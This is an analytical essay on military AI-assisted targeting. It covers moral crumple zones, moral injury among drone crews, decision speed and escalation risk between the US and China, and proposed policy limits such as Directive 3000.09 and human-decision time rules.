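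American news reports focused on the pilots' loss of control. The French investigators also listed problems with the aircraft's feedback and the crew's training, and Airbus had already begun replacing the type of sensor involved on other planes. The pilots made a basic mistake, but the aircraft sounded an alarm when they began to correct it.

Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. If a technician quickly typed a certain incorrect sequence of commands, the machine delivered a dose but displayed an error suggesting that it had not, so the technician might give another. The press and the courts focused on the manufacturer. Elish thinks the timing helped the technicians avoid blame, because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already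 traced the fault. She expects moral crumple zones to form mostly right after a well-publicised accident.

Elish chose these cases to illustrate a pattern and did not count how often it occurs. Her argument is about public perceptions more than legal liability. Both qualifications matter for the two cases Devitt uses.

### The Uber crash

In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) reported that prosecutors charged the car's human driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in September 2020. Devitt wrongly writes that the judge found the driver solely liable, and the article she cites dates from 2019, before there was a criminal case.

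Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The judge accepted a plea agreement, so there was no trial and no ruling that Vasquez alone was to blame. Prosecutors had earlier declined to charge Uber.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, identified a wider range of causes. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the probable cause as the driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency, along with Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk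 and Arizona's poor oversight of testing.

The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had deactivated the car's automatic emergency braking and relied on the driver to step in. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019) reported that the board's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first.

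The official inquiry criticised several parties, but the criminal case punished only Vasquez, which fits Elish's idea well. But Vasquez had more control than the Air France pilots, since watching the road would probably have been enough to prevent the crash. Uber was also at fault for giving one person, alone for hours, a monitoring job that decades of research show people do badly, so both could deserve blame.

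### The Kunduz hospital

Devitt's military example is the 2015 American strike on the Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz. She quotes a count that 12 of the 16 people involved were punished, and says that nobody at higher levels took responsibility for the systems that led to the attack.

The official record differs. CENTCOM (2016), the Central Command that later ran the war with Iran, explained that the 12 were the people still in Afghanistan, whom the commander there dealt with himself. Commanders in the United States took action against five more, one of whom was also among the 12:

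12 + 5 − 1 = 16.

All 16, including a general, faced some action. The penalties included removal from command, letters of reprimand, counselling and retraining. The commander in Afghanistan concluded that some of them had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. The investigators did not call the attack a war crime, because nobody involved knew the building was a hospital.

The crew were working under difficult conditions. Their gunship took off 69 minutes early to answer an emergency call, before they had received all the usual information, according to Stars and Stripes' *16 military personnel punished for deadly hospital airstrike in Afghanistan* (2016). The hospital was on a list of places not to attack, but the crew could not consult that list in flight. They had the right coordinates for a Taliban-held building about 400 metres away, but a fault in the aircraft's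 targeting system directed them to an open field. One crew member identified the correct building before the crew turned to the hospital. CENTCOM says fatigue and a high operational tempo also contributed.

This is a weaker example of a moral crumple zone than Devitt suggests, since the blame reached a general and some of those punished had broken rules. She also offers no evidence that any of them suffered a moral injury. But the penalties fell on people close to the attack, and Devitt notes that Doctors Without Borders never learned who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible. No AI was involved, so the case shows that ordinary equipment and procedures can also put people in a moral crumple zone.

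The school in Minab could produce a clearer case if the blame settles on the people who maintain target lists.

### Moral enmeshment

Some writers expect machines to protect soldiers from moral injury. Alexander quotes Paul Scharre, who wrote a book on autonomous weapons, as saying that fewer soldiers would presumably suffer if such weapons "bore the burden of killing". Others fear that people will stop caring about deaths they did not directly cause. Alexander thinks both sides underestimate how closely people become tied to the machines they work with. He uses the term "moral enmeshment" for cases where the operator feels responsible for what the machine does, even when the machine made the final choice.

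He has no data of his own and bases his argument on three sources. The philosopher Bruno Latour argued that a person and a tool act together as a "collective", so a Marine does not feel that the rifle did the killing. Research on bomb disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan found that soldiers named their robots, held funeral-like rituals for them, and occasionally risked their lives to save them. The third source is the philosophical problem of moral luck. In an example from Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child who darts into the road. The driver did nothing wrong, but we would think it strange if he felt no worse than a bystander.

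The lorry driver is the most useful of the three for fast targeting because he shows that a person can feel guilty without being to blame. An inquiry might rightly clear an officer who approved a strike on false information, and the officer might still suffer for years. The bomb disposal robots are less helpful because they travelled with their teams and saved their lives, and few people are likely to feel the same attachment to a ranked list of targets. Alexander's work is also less applicable because it concerns autonomous weapons. A Maven user gives the approval personally, so no theory of enmeshment is needed to explain why they would feel responsible for it.

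His argument and Scharre's could both be right, because they are about different quantities. Suppose 30 soldiers each have a 2% risk of moral injury, and a military replaces them with 30 drones and one operator whose risk is 20%. The expected number of injuries falls from 0.6 to 0.2, but the operator is ten times as likely to be injured as each soldier was. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate how machines could reduce moral injury overall while concentrating it in a few people. The overall reduction might disappear if the drones made it easy to launch 30 times as many attacks.

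There is a little evidence for indifference. In the Belgian experiment by Salatino and colleagues, advice from an AI slightly lowered participants' sense of responsibility, though nobody really died. Alexander adds that people who feel detached at the time may think differently about it years later, which a short experiment cannot detect.

### What drone crews report

Drone crews offer the closest test of these claims, because distance already protects them from danger. If that were enough to protect their minds, they should have better mental health than pilots who fly over the battlefield. One American comparison that Alexander cites found no significant difference between the two groups in diagnoses of PTSD, depression or anxiety. Other studies he cites found more symptoms among drone crews. Neither result suggests that distance strongly protects mental health, and crews who had become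 indifferent would be unlikely to report so much distress.

The task drone operators perform seems to affect them more than their distance from the battlefield. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a review from Chinese military hospitals, reports more guilt, shame and brooding among operators who carry out strikes than among those who only watch. PTSD rates may not differ much between the two groups, and the review calls some of this evidence preliminary. Operators who only watch instead report feeling helpless when they see people suffer and cannot step in.

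Most remote pilots are not harmed, but there appears to be no reliable figure for how many have a moral injury. *A thematic analysis of the moral injury* drew on ten Reaper operators, enough to explore what the experience is like but too few to estimate how common it is. Some crew members may also confide in a chaplain instead of a researcher. *Remote Battlefields, Real Wounds*, a 2026 article on military chaplaincy, describes chaplains as confidential counsellors for people in this position.

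Congress has ordered a study of drone crews that must also cover moral injury, according to SOAA, and it may provide better numbers. The US Air Force's research laboratory has also planned to compare 16 kinds of remote combat exposure with four measures of moral injury, and to test whether support from colleagues or leaders makes a difference. The slides from AFRL (2026) list 128 analyses, each testing three effects. About 19 of these 384 tests would look statistically significant by chance alone at the usual threshold, so the researchers will need to correct for this before reporting which experiences do the most harm.

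### Asking where responsibility stops

The interviews that Devitt proposes build on an established technique called the critical decision method. To its usual questions she adds others about responsibility, agency and capability. For example:

- At what points did you not feel responsible, and when exactly did that begin?
- How did you work out which person or system was responsible?
- When did you stop feeling free to apply your own considerations?
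- At what points did you not feel capable of making the decision?

Devitt does not give a scoring system, but some combinations of answers would be worth looking for.

| The operator's answers | Possible problem |
|---|---|
| Felt responsible but not free to decide | Risk of moral injury, or of taking blame for somebody else's choice |
| Felt free to decide but not responsible | Indifference, or too much trust in the software |
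| Felt responsible and free but not capable | Too little training, time or information |

If ten analysts all said they stopped feeling free to choose when the software hid the other possible targets, the designers would know what to change. Devitt proposes these questions but reports no trial of them, so it is unclear whether the answers predict moral injury or blame. A military would do better to ask them after an exercise than after a disaster, because someone facing a reprimand has good reason to remember having had no choice.

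### Speed or lack of control?

Surveys of military personnel suggest that moral injury has more to do with lack of control. *Risk Factors for Moral Injury Among Canadian Armed Forces Personnel* (Easterbrook, Plouffe and colleagues, 2022) analysed answers from 2,941 serving and former members. Of the stressful deployment experiences it covered, feeling responsible for an ally's death and being unable to respond to a threat because of the rules of engagement most strongly predicted moral injury scores. Before adjustment for other factors, the association was more than twice as large for being unable to respond as for coming under artillery, rocket or mortar fire.

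The Swedish veterans described similar experiences. One had prepared to rescue a police post under attack, but commanders refused permission. Another could not get a badly wounded civilian woman flown to the camp's hospital. *Characterizing Moral Injury and Distress in US Military Surgeons* (Ryu, Martin and colleagues, 2023) is a small interview study of 20 deployed surgeons, who traced their distress partly to horrific injuries and partly to rules and shortages, such as having to transfer civilian patients. These people suffered because they could not act, and more time would not necessarily have helped.

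None of these studies measured how fast people had to decide, so they cannot show that speed is harmless. The Canadian survey also relied on participants' memories, and people with a moral injury may be more likely to recall feeling responsible or powerless. The Belgian experiment did vary how much time people had, and haste lowered their sense of responsibility less than AI advice did. However, it measured how responsible people felt in a simulation, not lasting harm.

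Giving soldiers more control is not always better, because the rules of engagement that leave some of them feeling helpless also protect civilians. A military cannot prevent moral injury by letting everyone fire when they want to, but it can explain the rules and make sure that the people who wrote them share the responsibility when following them ends badly.

Speed probably does the most harm when it takes control away. An analyst who has three minutes but can look at a new image, reject the target and get support from a superior has more control than one who has an hour but can do none of those things. The Pentagon could check this by asking Maven users how long they had for difficult decisions and whether they could have refused, then tracking their moral injury scores over several years.

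The Kunduz airstrike supports this reading. Taking off 69 minutes early hurt the crew's chances of avoiding the mistake, partly because they left without information they would normally have had. The military later began loading the list of protected sites onto aircraft before departure, so a crew that has to leave early can now take the list with them.

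## Can one side slow down alone?

Even if the Pentagon accepted that rushed reviews cause mistakes and strain its staff, its officials might still refuse to slow down, because China might not. The Pentagon has put a version of this argument into its targeting doctrine, which it revised in April 2026 without announcing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a republished Bloomberg report, the new text warns that faster wars and rivals' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

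The argument assumes that China is ready to hand its decisions to machines and that the side that decides more slowly will lose. Chinese military writing only partly supports either assumption.

### Attacking the command system

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, describes modern war as a clash between "operational systems", the combinations of sensors, headquarters, weapons and supplies that let a force function. In 2018 RAND identified the PLA's theory of victory as "system destruction warfare", in which China would win by disrupting or paralysing the enemy's system and would not have to annihilate its troops. *PLA Systems Attack*, Wuthnow's slides for the US National Defense University, lists the command system as one of five key parts, along with the firepower, information, reconnaissance and support systems.

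The US Army teaches its troops to expect this. TRADOC's *Emulating China’s Systems Confrontation Warfare Concept for U.S. Army Training* (2025) describes the likely order of attack. The PLA would strike command posts first, finding them partly by their electronic signals and using jamming and cyberattacks as well as explosives. It would then target advanced weapons, support systems and finally morale.

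Like decision-centric warfare, this approach aims at the enemy's ability to decide. It gives American commanders a good reason to scatter and hide their headquarters, but a weaker reason to make decisions faster. Once a missile has destroyed a headquarters, it no longer matters whether the staff there could plan in one minute or 19. A force that needs software and data links for every decision may also give the PLA more targets. Faster decisions would help if they let the Americans destroy the missiles before launch, but that depends on finding them.

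### The battlefield singularity

CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, reported that some thinkers in China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) expected a battlefield "singularity", a point at which human thought can no longer keep up with the speed of decisions and combat. It also reported that the PLA recognised the importance of people and machines working together.

A singularity of this kind would come to some military tasks sooner than others. Ships' crews reached it decades ago in defending against incoming missiles, which is why they have guns that can fire automatically, but a staff deciding whether to bomb a bridge may never reach it.

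The idea has since become part of the Western case for speed. In *Mosaic Warfare og fremtidig amerikansk krigføring*, a report for Norway's defence commission, Reichborn-Kjennerud (2022) places mosaic warfare in a debate where people use terms like "battlefield singularity" and "hyperwar" and assume that speed equals victory. He objects that American military concepts have long confused winning battles with achieving political aims, and that history shows no dependable link between the two. The United States hit thousands of targets in Iran within weeks and was still striking the country in September.

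Chinese experts have similar fears about the United States. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that they tend to overestimate American military AI compared with what public sources show. In another study, CSET reviewed 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022. Many of the writers worried that the PLA was behind in fielding AI, but they also saw the technology as a chance to catch up or overtake. Each country can therefore justify hurrying by pointing to an exaggerated picture of the other's capabilities. These studies predate the latest AI models, so the gap may have changed.

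### Who commands in China

China's official military newspaper, the *PLA Daily*, published more articles in 2025 than in 2018 stating that a human commander holds final authority over AI-supported operations, or responsibility for them. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched the newspaper's articles from January 2018 to June 2026 by keyword and found 45 such articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025.

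That increase came largely from growth in the newspaper's coverage of AI, from 967 articles to 2,513. The share of those articles making the point about commanders rose only from about 5% to 6%. A keyword search also can't show whether officers believe the message. But the message has been consistent. The usual reason given is that only a person can bear responsibility for war, and Western critics make a similar argument.

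China's purchases suggest more enthusiasm for machines. Lim cites an analysis of thousands of procurement requests, which found that the PLA was building AI prototypes for targeting, cyber operations, submarine tracking and decision support. According to the analysis, Chinese leaders may want AI to compensate for officers they consider inexperienced and do not fully trust. Xi Jinping has meanwhile removed many of the most experienced officers. By January 2026, five of the six members he had appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 were gone.

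Lim thinks these purges could make the software worse. An officer who has watched superiors disappear has a reason to exaggerate how ready a unit is, and planning software that relies on such reports will propose operations the unit cannot carry out. The *PLA Daily* has published many articles on poor data, but Lim found none that connected the problem to officers' fear of the leadership. Software that finds ships in satellite images would be affected much less, since it does not depend on officers' reports.

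China could therefore become very quick at finding targets while its planning remains unreliable. The United States would then have good reason to move its ships and launchers quickly, but little reason to copy China's planning.

### How two fast forces could start a war

Chinese defence experts also worry about losing control of a crisis. Bresnick (2024), in *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, reviewed more than 50 Chinese academic articles, mostly by people connected to the PLA or the defence industry. In almost every article that discussed escalation, the writers argued that AI would make it harder to control. They feared that operations would move too fast, that machines would take decisions nobody could explain, and that a conventional clash could become nuclear. Official Chinese theory, by contrast, holds that Beijing can control military crises and even benefit from them.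 Bresnick cautions that the articles are not official guidance.

In *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Nouwens expects the risk of escalation to rise if the PLA adopts AI-supported command, because outsiders would not know how it reached its decisions or what data it used. An American commander who saw Chinese ships turn suddenly might not know whether Beijing had ordered the turn or a software error had caused it.

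Mosaic warfare is meant to create this kind of uncertainty, and Clark and colleagues warn that an enemy who misreads it might strike first. They propose keeping some traditional ships and formations among the forces that face rivals every day to reduce that risk. But they suggest using a larger share of small, flexible units against great powers than against regional ones, which would create more confusion in confrontations with great powers, where a misunderstanding could do the most damage.

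A made-up example shows how haste could matter. Suppose that American and Chinese forces have 50 close encounters during a crisis. In each encounter, each side's software has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting an attack. A crew with ten minutes to check catches 90% of these false reports, while a crew with ten seconds catches 20%. If a crew opens fire whenever it misses one, the chance that a hurried side fires by mistake at least once is

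1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.8)⁵⁰ = 33%.

A side that takes ten minutes has about a 5% chance of firing by mistake. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one side fires by mistake is as follows.

| | China takes ten minutes | China takes ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| **US takes ten minutes** | 10% | 36% |
| **US takes ten seconds** | 36% | 55% |

With these numbers, the United States could cut the risk from 55% to 36% by slowing down alone, because it would make fewer mistakes of its own. The risk would fall further if China slowed down too.

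The table leaves out real attacks, in which spending ten minutes on checks could mean losing a ship and its crew. A force that can survive the first strike can wait longer before firing. Cheap, scattered units might help here, because a commander who risks losing a few drones is under less pressure to fire than one who risks losing an aircraft carrier. This benefit of a mosaic force does not depend on quick decisions.

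Bresnick and Nouwens give reasons to worry about how speed affects escalation, but they do not measure the effect. CSBA's scripted wargames could not measure it either. Clark and colleagues want future games to include a human opponent and to examine what happens when the enemy has a mosaic force too. Those games should also record how often a team attacks because it has misread the other side.

### Limits on military AI

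Governments, campaigners and one AI company have tried or proposed limits. Nearly all of these require a person to be involved at some point in a decision but don't restrict how fast it is made.

| Measure | Does it limit speed? | Does it require a person? |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | No, though its reviews can delay new weapons | Yes, but not to approve every strike |
| Proposed five-second rule | Yes, slightly | Yes, before an autonomous weapon attacks |
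| UN talks on autonomous weapons | No | Not yet, because there is no treaty |
| US and Chinese statements, 2024 | No | Yes, for the use of nuclear weapons |
| US and Chinese statements, 2026 | No | Yes, for "major" military actions, according to the US |
| Anthropic's contract terms | No | Yes, by keeping Claude out of fully autonomous weapons |

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023), by Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 original, reviews the January 2023 version. Under the directive, weapons must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before use. A weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended,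 or stop and request more instructions. That last rule limits how long and how far a weapon can operate, but not how quickly anyone decides.

The directive requires human judgement, but not a human in the loop. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a commander can satisfy it by assessing the situation and deciding to launch a weapon that then picks its own targets.

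The directive also does not apply to systems that are not weapons, which leaves a large gap for decision support. Maven recommends targets but does not fire at them, so the directive appears not to cover it. A drone that chooses one target by itself may need approval from three senior officials, while software that proposes 1,000 targets for people to approve does not. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* finds it unclear where AI agents that plan operations would fit.

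On 5 June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth, concerned that a rapid rewrite could endanger American troops and their allies. He asked what would protect them if the new text shortened testing or left commanders less able to exercise judgement.

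Others want the update to close the gap. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the software that connects sensors, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. The House Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning. Bryan Clark, who led the CSBA study, called this a "big change", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The Senate's draft is more detailed, but Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the passage of both drafts through Congress as uncertain. Applying the directive to Maven could bring more testing, but the current text does not guarantee reviewers a minimum time per target.

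*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American AI policy group ARI, proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not cover urgent defence. Five seconds might be long enough to stop an obvious malfunction, but one person could still approve 1,000 attacks in 83 minutes. Israeli officers reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender, four times the proposed minimum. Because the rule concerns autonomous weapons, it would probably not affect Maven.

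International talks have produced even less. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons under a UN convention in 2013, and a decade later the UN set a goal of a binding ban on fully autonomous ones by 2026. Just Security reports that governments have not achieved this, partly because they disagree about how to define autonomous weapons. Such a ban would keep a person involved in the decision but wouldn't necessarily give that person more time to make it.

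### What Washington and Beijing have said

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that both governments included the point in their written accounts. The agreement covers very few decisions, but mistakes in those would be the worst.

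The 2026 understanding is broader and vaguer. After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the two had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He then narrowed this, saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No joint text recorded the military point. China's state news agency, Xinhua, said Xi had called for AI to remain "under human control", but the passage quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) does not mention military decisions.

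Neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Its scope depends on what "major" means. If the word refers to a whole campaign, the American war in Iran would have complied because a president ordered it, even if thousands of quick approvals followed from that one decision.

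An agreement on speed would also be hard to verify. Satellites can count missile silos but cannot show how long an officer looks at a screen, and engineers can change a software setting overnight. The two governments could still agree to phone each other before responding to an ambiguous incident, but this would help only if the other side answered. Bresnick recalls that China cut military channels after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, and did not take the American defence secretary's calls during the spy balloon incident of 2023.

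### A limit set by a supplier

In its dispute with the Pentagon over Claude, Anthropic tried to impose limits from outside government. The Pentagon had asked AI companies to allow the use of their models for "all lawful purposes". According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence but that current AI was not reliable enough to power them.

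The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the courts have split. In August 2026 a federal court in California struck down one designation and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). By mid-November, Anthropic was challenging that ruling.

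Anthropic's terms did not slow down targeting. Claude was already helping Maven's users list and rank targets while the company was defending those terms. The Pentagon then turned to other suppliers, so a company that limits its products may lose the work to a competitor. A law that applied to every supplier would avoid this, but as of April, Congress had not legislated on how the Pentagon uses AI models.

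### Where waiting costs little

A rival's speed matters most when its weapons are already in the air. If a ship's radar detects a missile 30 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, the crew has 100 seconds until it hits. If an interceptor needs 40 seconds to reach the missile, the crew has at most 60 seconds to decide. A navy cannot safely slow down alone here, because if it insisted on a two-minute review, the missile would hit before the review ended. Directive 3000.09 allows for this by not requiring senior review of supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against urgent attacks, provided they target objects and not people.

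Planned strikes are usually different, because the attacker often chooses the deadline and faster Chinese software cannot move a fixed target such as a bridge. Some fixed targets are harder to classify. Aircraft at an air base may leave within an hour of the first explosion, and a staff that waits to check the base might miss them. But analysts can study the base in peacetime, then use the last few minutes to confirm that nothing has changed. They cannot do that for a launcher that appears in a forest, so a side that waits alone in that case is at a real military disadvantage.

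Longer reviews also need not mean fewer strikes. At the average rate in Iran of about 340 targets a day, reviewing each target for ten more minutes would take five more people working 12-hour shifts. Each strike would come ten minutes later, but the force could still carry out as many in a day. The United States could add these reviewers regardless of what China decides.
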